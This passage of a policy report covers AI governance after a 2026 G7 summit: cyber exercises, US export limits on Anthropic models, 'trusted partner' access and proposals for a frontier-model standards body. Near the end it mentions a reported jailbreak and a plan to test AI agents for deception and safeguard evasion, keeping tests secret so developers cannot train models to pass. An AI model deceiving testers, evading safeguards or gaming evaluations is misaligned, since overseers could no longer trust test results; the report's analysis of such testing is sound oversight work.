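Before the ministers meet, staff in ministries and central banks gather survey results, reports from supervisors and the views of companies, and draft a text. The meeting usually produces a communiqué, and sometimes a workshop or an exercise. Each government then has to act at home. The finance minister may need to persuade an independent supervisor, which must decide whether to ask anything new of banks. The work can stop at any of these points simply because the agenda is full, and in 2026 the ministers also had to deal with a war in the Middle East and an energy shock.

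#### What the ministers did after June

The clearest follow-up came in Bangkok on 15 October, when the ministers and governors met alongside the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings. Katayama said the next day that the G7 intended to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). In a tabletop exercise, officials work through an invented crisis together, deciding at each stage whom they would call and what they would do, without attacking or switching off any real system.

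InternetUA's *Країни G7 проведуть спільні навчання для захисту фінансової системи від кібератак* (2026) reports that finance ministries and central banks would hold joint exercises to test how quickly they can spot a threat, share information and coordinate. The exercises would pay particular attention to attackers who use advanced AI. Private banks might join, depending on the scenario. An official at Japan's finance ministry said that the governments would use the results to assess their security protocols and update their instructions for responding to new threats. The organisers had not published the exercises' dates, scenarios or length.

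Sources differ on how firmly the G7 had decided to hold exercises. Colliander, relying on a Reuters report of Katayama's remarks, wrote that the meeting had taken a decision. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *G7*, the French presidency wrote more cautiously in its communiqué that participants had "discussed" how frontier models affect cyber risk in finance and how to strengthen "collective preparedness". Radiocor took this as only partial confirmation of an earlier *Financial Times* report about possible exercises. The ministers most likely agreed on the idea and left the details to their officials.

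Even so, the Bangkok meeting went beyond what "further discuss" required. An exercise can reveal problems that a discussion among ministers rarely does, such as an out-of-date telephone number or two authorities that each expect the other to warn the banks. But the accounts of the meeting deal with cyber risk and don't mention any discussion of productivity or jobs, or any role for AI developers in the exercises.

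Other bodies with many of the same members were also working on AI in these months, including the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the G20, the larger group that includes China, India and Brazil. In an August letter to the G20's ministers and governors, FSB chair Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England, warned about frontier models and singled out their potential effect on cyber risk. He asked authorities to take appropriate steps to support the safe release of models, and asked financial institutions to make sure they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the warning that these risks "will not respect national borders".

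Bailey's reference to the release of models goes beyond what the G7 leaders asked of their finance officials. Bank supervisors have no direct say in when an AI company releases a product, so other parts of government would have to act on it. The G20 ministers, who met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September, were more favourable towards AI. CADE's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that they backed investment in AI while calling for responsible innovation and financial stability.

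AI can also threaten the financial system without a cyberattack. If AI companies and their suppliers borrow heavily to build data centres and the expected income does not arrive, their lenders lose money. At its plenary meeting in Basel on 16 and 17 November, the FSB warned about the rapid growth of such debt and made AI one of its priorities for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). The leaders' request at Évian for a discussion of risks from AI "including in the financial sector" is broad enough to cover this danger.

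The FSB has its own members and programme and didn't need a request from the G7, so its work shouldn't be credited to Évian. National supervisors don't need a request either. Sweden is not in the G7, but Colliander reports that its financial supervisor has begun an in-depth review of how banks and insurers protect themselves against AI-driven attacks. Supervisors would probably have started this kind of work after Mythos whatever the G7 leaders had written.

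### The G7 Cyber Expert Group

The G7 set up the Cyber Expert Group in 2015, and the US Treasury and the Bank of England have co-chaired it in recent years. The group advises finance ministers and central bank governors, so it has no authority over banks.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's best-known products are short documents called "Fundamental Elements", which describe good practice in areas such as testing defences or managing outside suppliers. US Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response* (2025) announced one on 3 December 2025 about how the financial sector should respond to and recover from a cyber attack together. The group also publishes individual statements on new risks, including AI and quantum computing.

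Once the members agree on such a document, each national authority publishes it or points firms to it. The British finance ministry, for example, put the group's AI statement on the government website on 6 October 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025). A supervisor may later build the ideas into its own guidance, or an inspector may ask about them when visiting a bank, which gives the bank a strong reason to act on them. Until then, the document is only advice that the bank's security staff may not have read.

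#### The 2025 statement on AI

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) published its statement on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025, nine months before Évian. The five-page statement describes three ways AI affects cybersecurity. AI can help defenders, for example by detecting unusual network activity or fraud. It can also help attackers write convincing false messages or develop malicious software. Finally, AI systems can be targets, as when someone tampers with a model's training data.

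The group then lists questions for financial institutions, such as whether their incident response plans account for attacks that use AI and whether they have checked where their data comes from. Its separate suggestions for the authorities include building up their own expertise and talking to technology firms. The group stated that it was setting neither guidance nor "regulatory expectations", so the text creates no binding rules for financial institutions. The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) included the same disclaimer in its January 2026 roadmap for protecting financial data from future quantum computers.

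The statement was sound on shared suppliers. The group warned that a serious incident at a widely used AI provider could affect many institutions, and that the damage would depend on how critical the service was and how easily banks could replace it. The statement was weaker on the danger that came to worry ministers in May. The group noted that AI could help defenders detect software flaws and warned that it could help attackers exploit them more easily, quickly and widely, but gave no guidance on what to do if the number of serious flaws a bank must repair suddenly multiplied. That omission was reasonable in September 2025, but by the time of Évian the statement needed updating.

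#### What the group has done since Évian

The US Treasury (2026) and the Bank of Canada (2026) both list the September 2025 statement as the only AI document among the group's recent publications, the Bank of Canada as late as July. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no newer AI text from the group.

The group may have done work that it has not published. It marked its 2025 statement "TLP:CLEAR", a label security specialists use for documents that anyone may share. The same system has stricter labels for material that only named recipients may see, and a warning about an unrepaired flaw in banking software would get one of those. The leaders asked for more information sharing, which can happen entirely in private, but they also asked the group to identify best practices, which banks would need to read in order to use.

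The group completed a large cross-border exercise on 18 May, before the Évian summit, so it was not follow-up to the pledge, although the Bank of Canada published its notice about it only in July. According to the Bank of Canada, finance ministries, central banks, and bank and market supervisors took part in a simulated large-scale attack on all G7 countries at once, to test improvements that came out of the previous exercise in 2024. Neither of the two notices about the exercise mentions AI in the scenario. The group has also adopted a long-term plan to hold such exercises more often, so the ones Katayama announced in Bangkok may partly be exercises that were already planned, with a new theme.

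The group would be the natural organiser of the AI exercises because it has the experience and the contacts. It is less well placed to share information about the models. Its members know banking systems well, but knowledge of what a frontier model can do is held by the developer and within the classified process under the American order of 2 June, which makes no provision for sharing results with allies. A US Treasury official could therefore be unable to tell colleagues from the six other countries what they most want to know about the models.

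American influence over the group will grow in 2027, when the United States takes over the G7 presidency while its Treasury helps to lead it. This will give the US government a large say in how much the group tells other governments about American models. Francis Brooke, a senior Treasury official, said in the US Treasury notice that the department looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the group. That suggests the group will continue after the presidency changes, which not every G7 project does.

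### Cybersecurity agencies and the other G7 groups

The leaders' third request, for more dialogue between "cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups", was the vaguest because they didn't name the groups. The French chair of the digital ministers' meeting on 20 October supplied a list four months later. As 春夏冬 reports from a provisional Japanese translation, a footnote to the chair's statement names four existing channels:

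| Group | Members or place in the G7's work |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Not described in the footnote; the name points to officials who work for the digital ministers |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Belongs to the foreign ministers' work under the French presidency |

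The Cybersecurity Working Group best matches the leaders' wording, because its members are the cybersecurity agencies themselves. France's agency, ANSSI, hosted its meeting in Paris on 27 May, three weeks before the summit. The Ise-Shima group, named after the site of the 2016 summit in Japan, mostly deals with how states should behave in cyberspace. It would become important if governments had to decide whether another state was behind an attack on their banks.

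In its declaration after the Paris meeting, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) made a "shared understanding" of AI's cybersecurity risks one of its four priorities for the year. It noted that attackers were already using large language models and that AI systems had become valuable targets. Its main advice was to apply basic security measures more thoroughly and to repair the most critical flaws first. If models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them, choosing which ones to fix matters more than finding more.

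In mid-May the working group also published a list of minimum elements for an AI "software bill of materials", which Germany and Italy had negotiated. A bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. If researchers discover a flaw in one component, a bank with such a list can check within minutes whether it uses that component, when it might otherwise have to search its systems or wait for its suppliers to reply. The scheme only works if suppliers fill in the lists and keep them up to date, which the working group cannot make them do. A government could require it by law or as a condition of public contracts.

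The agencies use this channel to turn technical knowledge about attacks and flaws into advice for governments, software makers and users. Software makers have to do most of the repairs, so the agencies depend more on companies, many of them American, than on finance ministers. The working group planned a second meeting for the autumn to review progress and finish the year's work before the United States takes over its presidency in 2027.

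The October statement shows that governments had noticed a problem with dividing the work this way. If an AI developer learned that criminals were using its model to attack a program that hundreds of banks run, the cybersecurity agencies would deal with the program's maker and the finance officials would warn the banks. The digital ministries would probably talk to the developer, and the foreign ministries would take over if a hostile state seemed to be involved. None of the four groups is responsible for making sure the others know.

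The digital ministers therefore considered several ways to coordinate better, including a dedicated high-level group to link the different parts of the G7's work when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affected several of them. According to 春夏冬, the participants also saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models. The leaders had not asked the digital ministers to do any of this in the growth statement, but these discussions address the third request more directly than anything the finance ministers are known to have done. A dedicated group would also depart from the June text, in which the leaders had kept to "existing" groups.

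The chair said in a statement that the ministers had been able to consider the high-level group as one option among several, but they did not decide to create it. A chair's statement is weaker than a text adopted by all the members. France holds the presidency until the end of December, so unless the members act before then, the choice will pass to the United States.

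## Access to American models for "trusted partners"

The most urgent AI question at Évian was when the other six countries would regain access to the Anthropic models they had lost on 12 June. Diplomats and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", but there is no public sign that Washington adopted one. Lutnick withdrew the restriction for everyone on 30 June, and by then no government had published rules on who would count as trusted.

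### What diplomats said about the talks

The *Financial Times* broke the story. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), published on 16 June, relies on three unnamed diplomatic sources, who described an exemption from the ban for a limited number of partners. One said that several delegates had discussed it with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner on Monday 15 June. Another said that the partners could be countries or companies. The third expected no statement on the subject on Wednesday, the day of the AI lunch.

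Reuters wrote that "G7 leaders" had discussed the plan, but the source who described the conversations mentioned only delegates. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models* likewise describes exploratory talks between country representatives and US officials, who had not agreed on anything.

The talks went beyond one dinner. By 18 June Lutnick was leading meetings on the sidelines about wider access to advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Macron explored the trusted partners route with leaders and executives, and had discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This is hard to reconcile with Arthur Mensch's remark that nobody addressed the suspension directly at lunch, unless most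 of the bargaining happened in smaller meetings. Diplomatic sources told The National that the conversations were "delicate and evolving".

An unnamed White House official replied that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies" and remained committed to dealing with the security concerns about Anthropic's model. The official neither confirmed nor ruled out an exemption. The reply appears in GMA News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a longer version of the Reuters story.

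### What leaders said on the record

Macron spoke most openly. He said it was "a good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous the best models could be, but that the order was also "a bad thing" and in some respects "strictly nationalist" (Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026)). When a reporter asked whether France and the others had asked Trump to allow access, Macron said he had pleaded forcefully for the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself (Associated Press report in Newsday (2026)).

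According to Stargardter, Macron appealed to American interests, saying that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, and he expected progress on wider access in the coming weeks. He also wanted the countries' security agencies to cooperate first, so that governments could deal with each other directly. In case that failed, he promised more money for French AI companies.

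Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued at the lunch that access benefited both sides. Europe and the United States use each other's technology, she said, and "our financial systems are interconnected". This is her strongest point, because American banks would share the losses if an attack stopped European banks from paying them. She also said the two economies had complementary strengths, since American companies build the models and Europe is becoming a leading market for AI in industry.

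The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for intensive coordination with Washington and said the technology "should be available for all countries". He probably meant allies, because "all countries" would include China, which the sources presented as the reason for having a circle of trusted partners.

These leaders argued for access, but they did not set out who would qualify for a scheme or on what terms.

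### How an exemption could have worked

The US Commerce Department would probably have built on the approach in Lutnick's letters to Anthropic. The first letter required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before giving a foreign national access, with criminal and civil penalties for not complying (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). A foreign customer could only ask Anthropic to apply.

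On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex. These were more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). In his official letter, nine days after the Évian summit, he called them "certain trusted partners", applying the summit's phrase to Americans. The same method could have given allies access if the annex had named foreign organisations.

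Commerce could also have exempted whole countries, since American export rules already group countries by risk. No government published a design, so the table compares how the two options that the second diplomatic source left open would probably have worked.

| Question | Partners are countries | Partners are companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations in an approved country | Organisations on a list |
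| Who vets them? | Commerce assesses the country; its government or the AI developer screens users | Commerce checks each organisation |
| What conditions apply? | An agreement between governments on security and onward sharing | Terms for each customer, such as keeping logs of use |
| What happens if Washington withdraws access? | Every user in the country loses it | One organisation loses it |

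Approving access by country would have been more useful to allied governments, because their hospitals and banks would not have needed to ask Washington one at a time. But Semafor reports that US officials were concerned that Mythos had reached partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Approval by country might well have given that company access, because South Korea is an American ally and took part in the Évian summit.

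A company list deals with this problem but gives governments little basis for planning. In its analysis of the dispute, RUSI sees good reasons for tiered access, including vetting experts and controlling where they use a model, but it objects to tiers with no published criteria and no recourse for those denied access. Lutnick's letter had that weakness. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported, so one cabinet member could cancel even an approved organisation's permission.

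The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked it. If they were right, foreign customers never needed a licence to use the models remotely, and an ally that negotiated an exemption would have negotiated for access Washington had no authority to withhold. Most allies would probably have accepted an exemption anyway, because a model could fall behind the frontier before a court ruled.

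Mayer Brown suggests a more open alternative, in which Commerce would publish technical thresholds in a holding category for newly controlled technologies. Developers could then see which models were likely to concern the government, and allied governments could argue about the rule before losing access.

### An example: a bank in Frankfurt

In late June, European banks needed Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their payment software, but Reuters reported that none of them had Mythos. Anthropic said it had given selected organisations in more than 15 countries access to scan their own systems, including health, communications, power and water organisations.

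Under a company list, the bank would ask Anthropic for access, and Anthropic would ask Commerce to add the bank. Officials would want to know who owned the bank, which outside firms maintained its systems and who would use the model. If Commerce agreed and reused its 26 June wording, which covered each listed organisation's foreign employees, the bank's staff could use the model whatever their nationality. That wording does not mention contractors, so the outside specialists that banks often hire to test their security might need their own place on the list.

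The bank would then run the model on a copy of its software, away from real payments. If the model found a serious flaw in a component that 40 other banks also use, the bank would have to send the details to the component's maker to get it fixed, and the maker might be in a country that is not on any list. Mayer Brown notes that, on a narrow reading, Commerce was trying to control the models' offensive output. An official who took that view might object if the bank passed on working attack code. The scheme would therefore need a clear rule that partners may report flaws to whoever has to repair them, or it would help protect only the bank that found the flaw.

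If Commerce removed the bank from the list halfway through the test, the bank could still repair the flaws it had found, but it couldn't use Mythos 5 to search the remaining software or check the repairs. Meanwhile, attackers with another capable model would carry on. A careful bank would therefore keep a second model that it can run on its own computers, even if that model finds fewer flaws.

Under the country design, the bank would avoid the application, but access for every German bank could depend on relations between Berlin and Washington, including on unrelated subjects. This risk was plausible at the time of the Évian summit, where Macron was trying to avert a 100% American tariff on French wine that Trump had threatened in a dispute over digital taxes.

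### How the ban ended

Before anyone had settled these questions, Lutnick announced on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

In return, Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

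Macron had forecast progress within weeks, and it came in 13 days, but it is harder to credit the summit. Semafor reports that the government and Anthropic held intense daily talks from the start of the ban, and Lutnick's published reasons concern the company's safeguards. Complaints from allies may have added pressure, but no official has said that they changed the decision. RUSI regards the European meetings at Évian as an attempt to join a conversation that was really between the White House and Anthropic.

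Once the licence requirement ended, partners no longer needed an exemption. The allies' problem remained, however, because only Fable 5 returned to the general public. Mythos went to selected organisations, so foreign hospitals and banks still depended on whoever chose those organisations.

### Access for allies since July

Anthropic had been making that selection itself through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos to organisations that defend important systems. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the programme continued after the ban, with a plan to add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The European Commission was still trying to join. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 1 July that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its discussions with Anthropic, and that in the meantime it had GPT-5.5-Cyber, a cybersecurity model from OpenAI.

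The EU also had a delegation in the United States to arrange a regular technology dialogue, which Axios expected to cover frontier models. Regnier added that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", presumably to discourage Washington from asking for changes to EU rules in exchange for access.

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that US officials were now dictating which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. ChinaTechNews reprinted the CNBC story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, writes that the partner lists for Glasswing and its OpenAI counterpart, Daybreak, now required government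 approval.

The White House denied that it approves private companies' releases and described participation as voluntary. Several outlets repeated CNBC's claim, but they all relied on CNBC's reporting, so the only evidence is still two anonymous sources. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI agreed in June to let the administration screen users of its new model, which is consistent with CNBC's claim. If CNBC is right, a European hospital that applied to Glasswing in July needed the US government's consent even though no export order was in force.

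The voluntary framework that Trump ordered on 2 June could have settled which foreigners counted as trusted. Officials went through it with industry on 4 August. People briefed on the meetings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and excludes models that anyone can download. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

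The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so allies could not look up the answer. When Axios asked for comment for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the EU declined and the United Kingdom did not respond. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that American companies were eager to join a "trusted partner" programme for early access to models, but that outsiders did not understand how it worked. Some claims that Washington adopted the Évian idea probably stem from this programme, which has the same name but involves no agreement with the G7.

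The American AI Exports Program could also affect the terms on which allies buy. It supports selected groups of companies that sell AI abroad, and its help can include financing and preferential export licensing. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) predicts that it will influence the debate over restricted access. But the programme selects sellers, so a foreign bank would benefit only if its supplier belonged to a selected group.

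By September relations between Anthropic and Washington had improved, and Lutnick said the company was "back on the right side". Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) attributes much of this to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had spoken with Lutnick several times. It adds that personality differences had made the original clash worse. The allies' access had therefore depended partly on a personal relationship in which they had no role.

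In November, Commerce issued a formal rule on remote access to chips and servers. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the aim was to stop buyers from evading existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced computing equipment going to five more countries, with an exception for some American-owned buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One of the five is Brazil, which France had invited to Évian as a partner country. The rule does not settle whether Washington may license remote access to a model.

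As of early December 2026, foreign users had access through ordinary sales, company programmes and individual negotiations. No government had announced the kind of trusted partners scheme that diplomats discussed at Évian. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls the idea a "summit compromise" and describes its terms as if the two sides had settled them, but it cites no agreement, and the reporting from Évian suggests the idea was still under discussion.

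### Pax Silica

Some allies did join an American technology partnership that summer called Pax Silica, a US State Department initiative to secure supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. Ten new partners joined at its second summit, in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the total to 24. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new partners were the EU, three EU member countries (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan.

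Membership concerned the materials and equipment needed to build AI and did not include a right to use American models. Lutnick issued his list for Mythos 5 on the second day of the summit, and it contained only American institutions. Germany and the EU had just agreed to help secure the supply chain, but organisations in both were still waiting for access to the model.

Pax Silica could still give its members some influence. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes machines that the most advanced chip factories need. A government with something Washington needs can more easily ask for model access in return, though the non-binding declaration gives it no way to insist. The initiative's practical work so far has been more modest, with planned grants of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips, AI equipment and minerals, starting with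 a pilot in Panama's ports.

### The dispute over dependence

The American security case starts with Mythos's unrestricted capabilities, which Mayer Brown says include finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. US officials saw a risk that foreign military intelligence could obtain the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A company in an allied country may have owners or suppliers with ties to China, and the US government has fewer ways to inspect it than an American firm. On this view, it was reasonable to stop access first and work out safeguards afterwards, especially as the full ban lasted only about two weeks.

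More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts disagreed and asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The best reply to the security case is that nationality is a poor test of danger. An American can get around a model's safeguards as easily as a Canadian can, but the order barred only foreigners. Lutnick ended the ban after Anthropic promised better detection and reporting of misuse, which suggests that safeguards for all users mattered more than nationality. His defenders could say that export law was the fastest tool available and applies only to foreigners. That may justify the first few days of the ban, but it doesn't explain why the June list included more than 100 American institutions and no hospital in an allied country.

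Allied politicians saw the loss of Fable 5 as a warning about relying on one supplier. In the French parliament on 17 June, the deputy Paul Midy compared it to letting Trump decide whether France could use its nuclear deterrent or its reactors (Assemblée nationale's *Accès à Fable 5*). The economy minister, Roland Lescure, accepted the comparison and called the model extremely dangerous, because others could use it against France and because France could lose access to it. He pointed to an extra €650 million that the government had announced that morning for research, infrastructure and companies. Mark Carney said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to ABC News. Canada had already announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the large suppliers. In Britain, RUSI reports, a group including BAE Systems and Babcock plans to design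 a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

The strongest objection to building a European model is cost. Mistral, France's leading AI company, was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's estimated value (Semafor's *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). Al Majalla adds that even a European model would probably run on American chips, which Washington can also restrict. Midy's comparison with the French bomb, which he said took 15 years to build, is imperfect because a deterrent remains useful for decades, whereas a frontier model falls behind within months. Europe would therefore have to keep paying to stay level. Until it caught up, European banks that refused American models would have weaker tools.

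Macron's argument offers a middle ground between these positions, because American companies also depend on foreign customers. Cameron Kerry draws on his experience in the Obama administration to support it in Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*. After the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, he pressed the White House to consider the commercial damage. Officials at first treated the matter purely as a national security issue, but later declassified information and added safeguards for foreigners.

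This leverage works slowly. Washington cut off the models in one evening, while a government or a bank may need years to change suppliers. Customers can move faster if they choose downloadable models, which nobody can switch off once they are on the customers' own computers. Many of the most popular are Chinese, and RUSI warns that American restrictions could push developing countries towards them. In the same analysis, RUSI finds that closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult work of exploiting software flaws, where the Frankfurt bank would most need help.

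Most allied governments seem to be hedging. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government relations for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that these governments would join Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from such a policy, but his description fits what Germany and the EU did in June. They pressed for access to American models, joined Pax Silica and kept planning their own computing centres.

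## Proposals for common standards and testing of frontier models

The executives at the working lunch suggested another way allied governments might get access to American models. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards that companies and governments had discussed a US-led forum where democracies could try to agree on AI safety standards. He said such standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The leaders included none of this in their nine statements. France returned to the subject on 9 November with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a declaration that four G7 governments had signed by the next day. The United States took part in the meeting but did not sign.

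### What the executives and Macron asked for

Reporters could not attend the lunch, but Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed the main remarks of three guests. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for a "U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", meaning that democracies should stand together against authoritarian governments.

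Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse what models can do and give governments a place to cooperate. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. He also said that OpenAI would be "governed by the laws of the United States". That limits what the forum could do for the allies, because Washington could order the company to cut off foreign users even if the forum found a model safe.

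Amodei wanted a US-led coalition of democracies to control access to advanced AI and isolate shared adversaries such as China, while Altman favoured broad access once safeguards were in place. Common tests could support either approach, since a government can use the same result to justify releasing a model or restricting it.

Quartz (2026) reports Lehane's claim that non-US leaders did not dispute that Washington could take the lead. This is one company's account of a private meeting. The other companies did not immediately respond when Axios asked what participants had discussed.

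Macron used stronger language at his closing press conference, saying that the need for regulation had become clear and that it "must be undertaken on an international level". He called the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada had backed and the OECD hosts, a beginning and said governments now had to go further. A standard sets out how to test a model, whereas a regulation can forbid a company to release one that fails. But Macron's practical plan, the platform for cooperation between democracies, was also about common standards, so his position was closer to the executives' than his call for regulation suggests.

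Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said of AI that "we have to be very careful with it". In the remarks Axios quotes, he did not endorse a standards body or international rules.

In their call on minors, the leaders approved of common assessment methods for research on children's safety, the closest they came in writing to any of these proposals.

### The executives' written plans

By mid-July all three men had published fuller versions of their ideas, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares. Each took an existing regulator as a model:

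- Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He wants a federal agency that could block the release of a model from its first day.
- Hassabis chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers with the industry's money under federal supervision. His version would begin with voluntary reviews.
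- Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. His US-led forum would certify countries as well as companies, using access to models and markets as leverage.

Altman's plan would affect the other G7 members most directly, because they might need a certificate to keep their access. They would at least know the conditions in advance, which they did not on 12 June.

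The US government took most interest in Hassabis's design. Days after he published it, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering an independent body to vet the safety of AI models with input from industry (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which already supervises FINRA, would oversee the body. Fortune (2026) explains that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

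Hassabis hoped the body would be working "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Officials circulated a draft executive order to create such a body, but the effort stalled, as The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports.

Large companies have reason to want such a regulator because they already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires. Axios reports that critics fear the rules could entrench these companies. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups until they build models that can compete with the large companies' models.

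### How a standards body would work

A standards body has to decide which models it covers, write tests, get someone to run them, and pass the results to people who can act on them. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes this process in enough detail to follow one model through it.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. This would define the term, which the growth statement does not do. The body would have to raise the thresholds regularly because ordinary products would soon exceed them.

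Under Hassabis's proposal, the body would then write tests for cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious risks. He suggests testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. He would have the tests updated about every three months. Developers would help design them at first, but the body would later keep some secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer.

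The body could run the tests itself, which takes expensive computers and scarce staff, or it could accredit outside laboratories, checking their competence and then accepting their results. Hassabis's proposal combines the two. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with tests that bear on national security, and outside auditors would assist. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, the same maximum as in Trump's order of 2 June.

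Passing a test would still leave a lot of uncertainty about a model's risk. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a model to help with a cyberattack, and all of them fail. If real attackers' attempts resemble the tests and are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% would succeed (roughly three divided by the number of attempts). But a popular model might face 100,000 such attempts, and a 1% success rate would mean 1,000 successes. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the testers would need about 300,000 failures in a row. Real attackers also copy methods that work, so the true risk could be higher than the test results imply.

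Test results may be dangerous, since a full account of how a model broke into a payment system would help the next attacker. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details of dangerous capabilities. An allied government trying to protect its banks would find a public rating of little use and would need some of the confidential or classified material. Hassabis does not explain how other countries would get it.

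Under Hassabis's plan, cooperation with the testing body would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model from any country would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

Such a body could have helped in the dispute over Fable 5. When the leaders met, the only public account of the reported jailbreak was Anthropic's. A standards body could have given the code in question to Fable 5 and several rival models, then told all seven governments whether Fable 5 found anything the others missed. It could not have stopped Howard Lutnick from sending his letter, but the allies would have had some basis for judging the letter.

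Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom are former US government AI officials, support the general idea but see weaknesses in the FINRA model. They compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They also expect the EU, Britain, South Korea and Japan to resist letting an American body funded by American industry set international standards. Their remedies include seats for allied governments and a ban on using AI companies' money to define what "safe" means.

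Those remedies would help allies trust the results, but the body would be harder to create because Washington would have to share control of something it could build alone.

### Wheeler's conditions and his two precedents
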